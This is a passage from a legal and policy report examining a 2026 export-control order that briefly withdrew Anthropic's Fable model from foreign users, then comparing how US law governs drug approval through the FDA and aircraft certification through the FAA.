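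On the same day, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that officials had requested. No one has reported that it received an "is informed" letter. A source told Axios that OpenAI had no visibility into Anthropic's talks with the White House and was holding daily technical discussions of its own. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. The programme in Order 14409 is voluntary, but Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it.

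On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. In his letter he cited three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed version. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, fast warning of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Much of this extended Anthropic's existing work with CAISI.

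Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for deciding either question and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms of the commitments are still secret, so customers cannot tell what would count as a breach. (The firm's lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order.)

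Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic had argued its case on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the June dispute, because officials and engineers were using "jailbreak" for problems of very different severity.

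### What the order cost

Fable's users lost the model for 18 days, and their contracts mostly didn't cover the loss. According to Spencer Fane, suppliers usually offer credits for a short outage and let customers end the contract after a very long one, but this suspension fell between the two. The security researchers who opposed the ban complained that it was hampering work to defend software, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

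Some of the order's effects worked against its purpose. Rozenshtein observes that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Commerce took two weeks to exempt them.

The larger harm is to foreign confidence in American models. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues that controls that are too strict push buyers towards foreign suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own versions. His past examples include night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. He also thinks uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, and he expects no technical fix to be permanent. How many customers left American models because of the June order is unknown, and 18 days may have been too short for many to switch.

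### The two legal grounds

An "is informed" letter usually concerns sales to a particular customer, and Just Security notes that it often comes before a public rule. Such letters let Commerce stop a suspicious shipment without warning the buyer. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve these letters.

Lutnick's letter was of the same type but covered every foreign national in the world. He cited two sources of authority.

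**Section 744.22 of the export regulations** lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown considers that public information gave some basis for finding such a risk, given the models' reported capabilities. But a risk involving Chinese military intelligence doesn't justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer or a French hospital. Harvard Law Review also notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled. Commerce could argue that only a general ban would work, because anyone can use an open consumer service under a false name. That is a fair practical point, but it stretches a rule about particular countries to cover every country.

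**Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** seems at first to fit better. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it mentions informing a person that a licence is required. It isn't limited to a list of countries.

The difficulty is in the preceding subsection, section 4817(a), which requires several departments to identify the technologies that need control through a process that includes public comment. The power in section 4817(b)(1) applies to technologies identified that way. Kessler may therefore be right that "is informed" letters generally need no interagency review, but that may not hold for this letter. Commerce could reply that it named artificial intelligence as a candidate technology in a 2018 notice and asked for comments. However, listing a technology as a candidate is not a finding that it needs control,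 and no one in 2018 was commenting on anything like Mythos.

### Is answering a question an export?

Both grounds also require an export of something that Commerce controls. Anthropic would clearly have exported something if it had sent a disk of Fable's weights to Paris. Instead, a user in Paris typed a question, a computer in a data centre processed it and sent back an answer, and the weights stayed in the data centre.

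Export law covers some transfers that cross no border. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A typical case is a Chinese engineer reading secret chip designs in California. The rule exempts permanent residents. Commerce could use this rule to reach Anthropic's foreign employees, and it probably had authority over those who handle the weights directly.

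For everyone else, the question is whether using a model amounts to a "release" of its technology. Harvard Law Review argues that it does not. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights, design or source code.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had also consistently told industry that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Commerce took this position in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 in reply to questions about cloud computing. The first concerned companies that rent out computing power, the second the foreign staff who run such systems, and the third customers who use software online without downloading it. Businesses relied on these opinions, which were still on Commerce's website when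 Lutnick sent his letter.

Advisory opinions are not statutes, so Commerce can change its position. But the June letter did so for one company without acknowledging the earlier position. It also went further than the abandoned Biden rule on AI exports, which had covered model weights but not access to models. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology.

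Congress seems to have shared the old understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items. The bill, still pending in June, would hardly be needed if Commerce already had that power. Courts are cautious about such inferences because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. But together with three advisory opinions and a rule from the agency, the bill counts against Commerce.

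### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's most natural argument is that a user can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a user can copy much of what makes the model valuable, one could reasonably say that giving users access to the model releases its technology.

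Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. An engineer can work backwards from object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read, to something like the readable source code, but the process is slow and imperfect. Commerce nonetheless excludes object code from the deemed export rule. Distillation is also slow and imperfect, so it is hard to see why the possibility of it should count as a release. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so a limit on mass querying would address it while still letting a student ask a question.

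Rozenshtein suggested a cleverer theory based on the law's definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some software for attacking computer systems is controlled, so an answer that explains how to build it might itself be technology. That would remove the problem of showing a release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

This would be a good basis for an order about dangerous answers, but the June letter was about the models. Lutnick did not specify any kind of answer or name the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Most of what Fable produced had nothing to do with hacking, and answers it hadn't yet written were at most potential technology. Mayer Brown notes a further obstacle, which is that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". The regulations define "required" narrowly,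 to cover only the information peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. That test is hard to meet if a weaker model gives the same answer.

Rozenshtein himself recognized that a total ban would also require Commerce to show that Fable's filters were so unreliable that only closing the whole service could keep dangerous answers from foreigners. The legal question therefore depends on the facts in dispute between Amodei and the White House.

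Rozenshtein called the framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that week that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". Now that the letter is public, Bullock's assessment seems more accurate. An order limited to weights, or to defined kinds of cyber assistance, would have been much more likely to be lawful.

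Commerce had other options. Mayer Brown mentions 0Y521, a temporary category in the export regulations for items that need control before officials have worked out a permanent classification. To use it, Commerce would have had to publish the technical features that caused concern, so every developer could have seen them.

### Old statutes and major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency decide something of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court gave the doctrine its name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency move the country's electricity supply away from coal. The justices were suspicious because the agency had found a large new power in a little-used section and Congress had declined to enact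 similar programmes.

A challenger could make much the same argument against the June order. Commerce read a statute about exports as giving it the power to withdraw a commercial product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people used. It did so after telling companies for years that the export rules did not cover online access, and while Congress was considering whether they should.

Two points favour the government under the major questions doctrine. First, the Export Control Reform Act is only eight years old, and Congress wrote it to cover technologies that nobody had yet identified, so relying on it here is different from basing a climate programme on a 1970 law. Second, the doctrine may be weaker in national security cases. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never used it in that field. When the Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, only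 three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

Here too, a court may be able to decide the case by reading the text in the ordinary way. If "release" means revealing technology, and a user's prompt reveals none, the court would not have to decide whether the case raises a major question.

### Why no court has decided

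Anthropic's best factual argument is that the government singled out one model for something rival models could also do. But Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, so a judge could not overturn the order merely because Lutnick had ignored that comparison.

A company can still argue that an official acted outside the statute altogether, but the standard is hard to meet. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said this kind of claim is available only when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition. An agency that has merely misread its statute will usually win, so Commerce could prevail even if it is wrong about what "release" means.

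That limit does not apply to constitutional claims. Bullock raised the First Amendment, since courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. A company could also claim that officials were punishing it for its views. Judge Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, which shows that such claims can succeed even when the government invokes national security. Anthropic would still have had to prove the motive behind the export order separately.

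A developer could in theory ignore the letter and defend itself later, but few executives would try because a wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic complied and negotiated. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thought a lawsuit by the company would be impractical but plausibly winnable, and accepted that the White House needs some power to take a model like Fable offline for a good reason.

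A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order. The start-up makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable, and had employees in Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials". Congress has protected such materials from emergency controls under a different law, the 1977 act at issue in the tariff case.

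Legion wanted Fable back, and access returned eight days after it sued. It then dropped the suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). If the suit had continued, the government could have argued that nothing was left to decide. It made that argument in U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case about export controls on files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating them. Courts sometimes reject the argument when an agency could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option open.

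## How does the law decide which medicines may be sold?

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, has approved it. Congress wrote the rules for approval itself, which it has not done for frontier AI models. It defined the evidence a drug company must produce and gave companies facing refusal the right to a hearing and an appeal. Congress built this system in stages, usually after a disaster.

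### From silence to approval

In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, as a liquid that children would swallow. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the taste and smell but did not test for toxicity, which no law required. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a 1995 history, puts the deaths among patients at 105. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Even then, the agency had to rely on the technicality that the word "elixir" implied alcohol, which the product did not contain.

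A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stalled in Congress for five years. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but still had not acted. The deaths prompted Congress to move the bill forward. *Part II*, a chapter of FDA's official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions too. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938.

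A manufacturer had to file an application with evidence of safety, which took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period, to 180 days at most. The agency could refuse to let an application take effect, or suspend one on new evidence of danger, as the Supreme Court explained in a 1973 opinion published by FindLaw. The FDA's history calls this premarket approval, which slightly overstates the agency's control, because a drug could go on sale if overworked officials did nothing.

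Thalidomide showed how much this depended on the individual official. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, restarting the 60-day clock each time. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, partly because Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law barely regulated.

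Congress unanimously amended the 1938 law in 1962. The most important change had little to do with thalidomide, which the law had already kept off the American market on safety grounds. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to make companies prove that their drugs worked, as part of a campaign against high prices, and the thalidomide scandal got his bill passed. From then on a new drug had to be "shown to be effective, as well as safe", in the words of Senator James Eastland, quoted in an appeals court opinion on Justia. The FDA also had to approve each application, whereas before a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object. Companies needed patients' consent for most trials. The effectiveness requirement also applied to drugs already on sale, and the FDA eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 older products ineffective.

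The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its label claims. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the claims are true. A well-controlled trial compares patients on the drug with similar patients who are not taking it, so that researchers don't mistake ordinary recovery for an effect of the drug. The FDA traditionally wanted two such trials. Since 1997 the statute has also allowed one, backed by confirmatory evidence.

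The burden of proof is on the company. Officials must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, and also if the tests merely fail to show that it is safe. (No drug is harmless, so in practice they weigh its risks against its benefits for the people who would take it.)

### One drug, from first trial to withdrawal

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went through every stage of this process and still did great harm.

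A company that wants to test a drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the submission unless officials impose a "clinical hold", for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. Officials must explain the hold in writing and answer any written request to lift it within 30 days.

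Human testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 tries the drug on a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 gives it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Before the main trials, a company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on their design and size. After testing begins, officials can't change that agreement without the company's consent unless the director of the reviewing division finds a substantial new scientific problem. This protects companies, whose trials can take years, from the FDA changing its mind merely because its staff have changed.

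Merck applied to sell Vioxx in November 1998. An application contains full reports of the trials, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and a proposed label. FDA staff check the company's analysis, may inspect its factories, and sometimes consult a committee of outside experts. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after a fast six-month review, based on data from about 5,000 patients who had taken it. The approved label states the uses and doses for which the company may promote the drug, but doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes.

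In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 patients, 0.4 per cent of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning itself, so it negotiated with Merck over the label until April 2002. In September 2004 a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx, and Merck withdrew the drug. Around 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

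The trials before approval were poorly suited to finding this, because heart attacks are common anyway and a moderate increase is hard to see among a few thousand people followed for months. Monitoring after sale has to detect such an increase, and the law had left that monitoring weak. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new safety warnings and require further trials of drugs already on sale.

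### How long the FDA may take

The statute gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agree to more time. If the company asks for a hearing within 30 days, it must normally begin within 90 days after that. A company that loses can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

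Despite the 180-day limit, the average review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. To speed up reviews, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency promises to decide most applications by a target date. The original targets were 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, which is for a drug that might improve treatment of a serious disease. By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months.

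The FDA's target for reviewing an application is now 10 months for standard review and still six for priority review. For most new drugs, these periods start only when the FDA accepts the application, after a 60-day check that nothing essential is missing. A company therefore usually waits 12 months from submission under standard review, or eight under priority review. The FDA can meet its target by sending a list of deficiencies instead of an approval.

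The FDA negotiates these targets with the industry in a letter, and no law requires the agency to meet them. They have still made reviews fairly predictable, as a former FDA official explains in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process* (2026). The fees now pay for more than half of the drug review budget, which worries people who think an agency should not depend on the companies it judges. Congress must renew the programme every five years, next by September 30, 2027.

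### Exceptions that Congress wrote in

The statute has separate rules for patients who can't wait for complete evidence and for drugs that turn out to be too dangerous to leave on sale during a long hearing.

| Decision | Who makes it | Necessary finding | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | FDA | Adequate tests show safety, and substantial evidence shows the claimed effect | Before a refusal |
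| Accelerated approval | FDA | The drug affects an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit | Before a refusal; a faster procedure for withdrawal |
| Emergency use authorisation | FDA, after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it | The product may be effective, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available | None |
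| Ordinary withdrawal | FDA | Evidence shows the drug is unsafe, or no longer supports its safety or effect | Before the withdrawal |
| Emergency suspension | The health secretary personally | The drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health" | Afterwards, on an expedited schedule |

Accelerated approval began as an FDA regulation in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, and Congress later wrote it into the statute. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a further trial to find out. If that trial fails, withdrawing the drug can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and a follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020 but did not do so until April 2023. In December 2022 Congress simplified the withdrawal procedure and let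 the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval.

Congress created emergency use authorisation in its modern form in 2004, with biological attacks in mind. It lets the Food and Drug Administration authorise a medicine that "may be effective", a much lower standard than the substantial evidence required for ordinary approval. The statute commits these decisions to the agency's discretion, so courts can do very little about a bad decision.

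The health secretary has had the power to suspend a medicine in an emergency since 1962, but no secretary used it for the next 15 years. It was first used on phenformin, a pill for adult diabetes. The drug sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. On April 22, 1977, a consumer group asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend it as an imminent hazard. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6 and held a public hearing on the emergency petition a week later.

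Califano suspended phenformin's approval on July 25. He relied on FDA estimates that the drug was killing four to 60 patients a month, and that the ordinary procedure would take another six to 12 months. He also considered whether patients could safely switch to other treatments. His order gave them 90 days to switch, and allowed a restricted supply for the few patients who needed the drug.

Seven doctors and six patients challenged the order in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), heard by the District Court for the District of Columbia. They argued that data available for so long could not amount to an emergency. Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the normal process could finish, even without a sudden crisis. He also checked whether Califano had rationally connected the evidence to the decision, but did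 not require Califano to prove that his side of the medical argument was right.

This emergency was slow by the standards of June 2026, with six months between the petition and the end of general sales. People may have died because of the delay, but everyone could see the estimates, the order included the reasons for the decision, and four of the people who later sued had already testified against a suspension.

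### Has the gate done more good than harm?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments, in a 1973 paper. He fitted a statistical model to the number of new drugs introduced before 1962 and used it to estimate how many would have been introduced afterwards without the new law. The model predicted about 41 a year, but companies introduced about 16. Peltzman found little sign that the amendments had mainly kept out useless drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

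Critics pointed out that introductions of new drugs had been falling since 1959, three years before the law, perhaps because chemists had already made the easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this explanation in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not yet required proof of effectiveness. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in America and a third in Britain. That suggests the stricter American rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, and that something else caused the rest of the decline.

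A count of new drugs also gives a worthless pill the same weight as an important antibiotic. The FDA found that nearly a third of older products did not work. This counts against Peltzman's view that few useless drugs were on sale, although many of those products were combinations or minor variants, not the new substances he counted. The amendments very probably delayed or prevented some useful drugs, but it is much less certain how many, or how many people died as a result.

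Deadlines raise a narrower problem. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a user-fee deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons and which later received a black box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In the first version of the study, they found such problems in 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others.

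The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, pointed out that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then published his data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that his team had missed "four or five" warnings but said the FDA's records omitted many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs, compared with 5 per cent of 226.

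The gap remained after the correction, but it is based on roughly 13 troubled drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Its cause is also unclear. Reviewers may rush as a deadline approaches, or the hardest applications may use up all the available time. A later deadline would help much only if reviewers are rushing. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a larger dataset and found that decisions do pile up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then again had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the first study.

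Even if deadlines cause some harm, faster review may be worth it. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the user-fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They put the extreme upper limit on the harm at about 56,000 years of life, counting the damage from every drug that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety. They inferred the benefits largely from drug sales, which are a poor guide to health when patients and doctors have been misled about a drug, as they were about Vioxx, which sold extremely well. Still, even the low estimate of the benefits is more than twice the upper limit on the harm. The comparison also includes patients who suffer because a good drug arrives late, who seldom complain to Congress because they rarely know that a delay hurt them.

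### Pressure from above

A statute doesn't keep politics out of decisions about medicines. On March 28, 2020, nine days after President Trump praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine at a briefing, the FDA authorised, on thin evidence, its emergency use for some hospital patients with COVID-19. In a later British trial, 27 per cent of the 1,561 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent of the 3,155 given ordinary care. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15. Rick Bright, the official who had formally requested it, alleged that his superiors had wanted much wider access and that he had accepted the hospital limit as a compromise. The health department disputed his account.

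That autumn, however, the FDA kept its standard for vaccines despite White House resistance. Its scientists wanted at least half of the participants in each vaccine trial to have two months of follow-up after their last dose before emergency authorisation. That made a decision before the November 3 election very unlikely. Trump said the plan sounded like "a political move", and the White House held up the guidance. On October 6 the FDA published the standard in a briefing document for its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the guidance. The agency authorised the first vaccine on December 11, after a trial with about 44,000 participants.

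The same statutory phrase, "may be effective", applied in both cases. It was loose enough to allow the hydroxychloroquine decision, and it did not require the two months of follow-up expected for vaccines. That stricter standard survived because career scientists insisted on it and published it, and because the manufacturers, who needed people to trust the vaccines, had publicly promised not to cut corners.

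The next dispute was over whose products the FDA should review first. In June 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced "national priority vouchers", which promised a decision in one to two months instead of the usual six to 12 months from submission (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025, *FDA’s New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*). To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five priorities, which included affordability and manufacturing in the United States as well as medical need. Congress had approved the FDA's earlier programmes for speeding up reviews, but not this one. A company could apply with a 350-word statement, and officials sometimes offered vouchers to companies that had not asked for one.

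Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that White House announcements of price cuts by drug companies repeatedly came with vouchers for the same companies. This doesn't prove that the companies traded price cuts for vouchers, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the FDA kept its reasons for each award private.

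It was also unclear who was approving the drugs. The FDA's own description, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, states that review teams make independent recommendations and that the usual drug centre makes the final decision. Perrone's sources described a vote by a committee of senior leaders, in which the staff who had read the data had no vote. According to CSPI (2026), a consumer group, the commissioner chaired the review council but did not vote on whether a drug was approvable. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme's legality, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that normal procedure was being followed. BioSpace's *Pazdur Questions Legality, Safety of FDA’s Expedited Drug Approvals Programs* reports that Richard Pazdur, who became head of the drug centre in November 2025, also had legal doubts.

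FDA staff came under pressure over Eli Lilly's obesity pill. Lilly wanted the agency to finish its 60-day check of the application in one week, and the two sides settled on two weeks. When reviewers complained that chemistry data seemed to be missing, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound, according to one person involved. The FDA later approved the pill.

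But the statute did restrain the programme. A drug with a voucher still needed substantial evidence, and officials delayed two reviews partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death. A commissioner who wanted to approve a drug with no convincing trial would have had to break the law openly. The statute mostly left open the order and speed of reviews, and a commissioner could use that freedom to favour one company over its competitors without changing the standard of evidence. A competitor could sue over unequal treatment, but it would be suing the agency that reviews its own drugs.

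Representative Jake Auchincloss called the programme illegal because Congress had never authorised it (Office of Rep. Auchincloss, 2026). Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, told Perrone that the commissioner had broad power to reorganise reviews, but he doubted that the vouchers would last because they rested on a press release.

Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again overseeing the timetable for the programme's nine remaining drugs (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The health department says the pilot is continuing. The FDA has approved 12 of the 22 drugs that received vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have.

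## How does the law certify and ground aircraft?

No airline may put a new model of aircraft into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, has certified it. The FAA can also ground a certified model within hours. Congress gave it both powers, and flying became extremely safe under them. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months and killed 346 people. The agency had the authority to demand changes, and its engineers were capable of spotting the fault, but Boeing held most of the knowledge about the software involved and too little of it reached them.

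### Three statutes

The aviation industry asked to be regulated, whereas drug laws mostly followed disasters. In the early 1920s almost anyone could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it, and frequent crashes frightened off passengers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department blamed the airline, but the department also ran the radio beacons that pilots relied on, so it was judging its own work. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved regulation to a new authority and gave investigations to a separate Air Safety Board, which President Roosevelt abolished two years later.

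In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Congress then passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA and put it in charge of both safety rules and air traffic control. The FAA's present power to issue emergency orders traces back to that act, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

### A design, a factory and an aircraft

The FAA issues three certificates before an airliner carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly, as the National Academies explain. The FAA can therefore act against a factory's production problems without withdrawing its approval of the design.

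The FAA must issue a type certificate if it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations and minimum standards. This requirement is in the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. An applicant who meets the standard is entitled to the certificate, regardless of what officials think of the company.

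The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which regulations apply, normally those in force on the day of the application. For an airliner, these stay fixed for five years. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by analysis, laboratory tests or test flights. FAA engineers review the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The programme for the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, took nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026).

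Many of the regulations set a level of safety and leave the design to the manufacturer. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA treats as about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Less serious failures may be more frequent. The manufacturer proposes a severity rating for each failure, so an error in the rating can exempt a dangerous system from the strictest requirements.

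When an aircraft design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design. It normally publishes a draft and takes comments, and the conditions must give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. This lets the FAA apply a statutory standard to new technology without a new law from Congress.

The Boeing 787 shows how certification works and how it can fail. The plane used large lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn, but the FAA had written its rules for older types of battery. In 2007 the agency set nine special conditions, including one against uncontrolled rises in temperature. Boeing predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days and the FAA grounded the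 fleet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that investigators later found inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and lax FAA oversight. The special conditions covered overheating, but the tests did not show whether the batteries met them.

Most new airliners are versions of older ones, and their makers can apply to amend the existing certificate. This saves the FAA from reviewing parts that have worked for decades, but it also means that some old standards still apply. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When it certified the MAX on March 8, 2017, it let Boeing leave out a modern system that ranks cockpit warnings for the crew, because it accepted that adding the system would be impractical and expensive.

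### Why manufacturers check their own aircraft

Congress has allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to private individuals since 1950. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and a manufacturer's specialists usually know a system better than a government inspector could. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

Since 2009 the FAA has delegated certification work mainly through Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. The company pays them, but they are supposed to represent the agency when they approve a test or an analysis. The FAA was meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical features for itself. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their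 own aircraft.

The safety record is the best argument for delegation. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. If the government did all the checking itself, it would need far more engineers and would probably have to hire many of them from the manufacturers.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA under this arrangement said they had felt "undue pressure". The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

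### What the certifiers knew about MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the plane handle differently when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without a command from the pilot.

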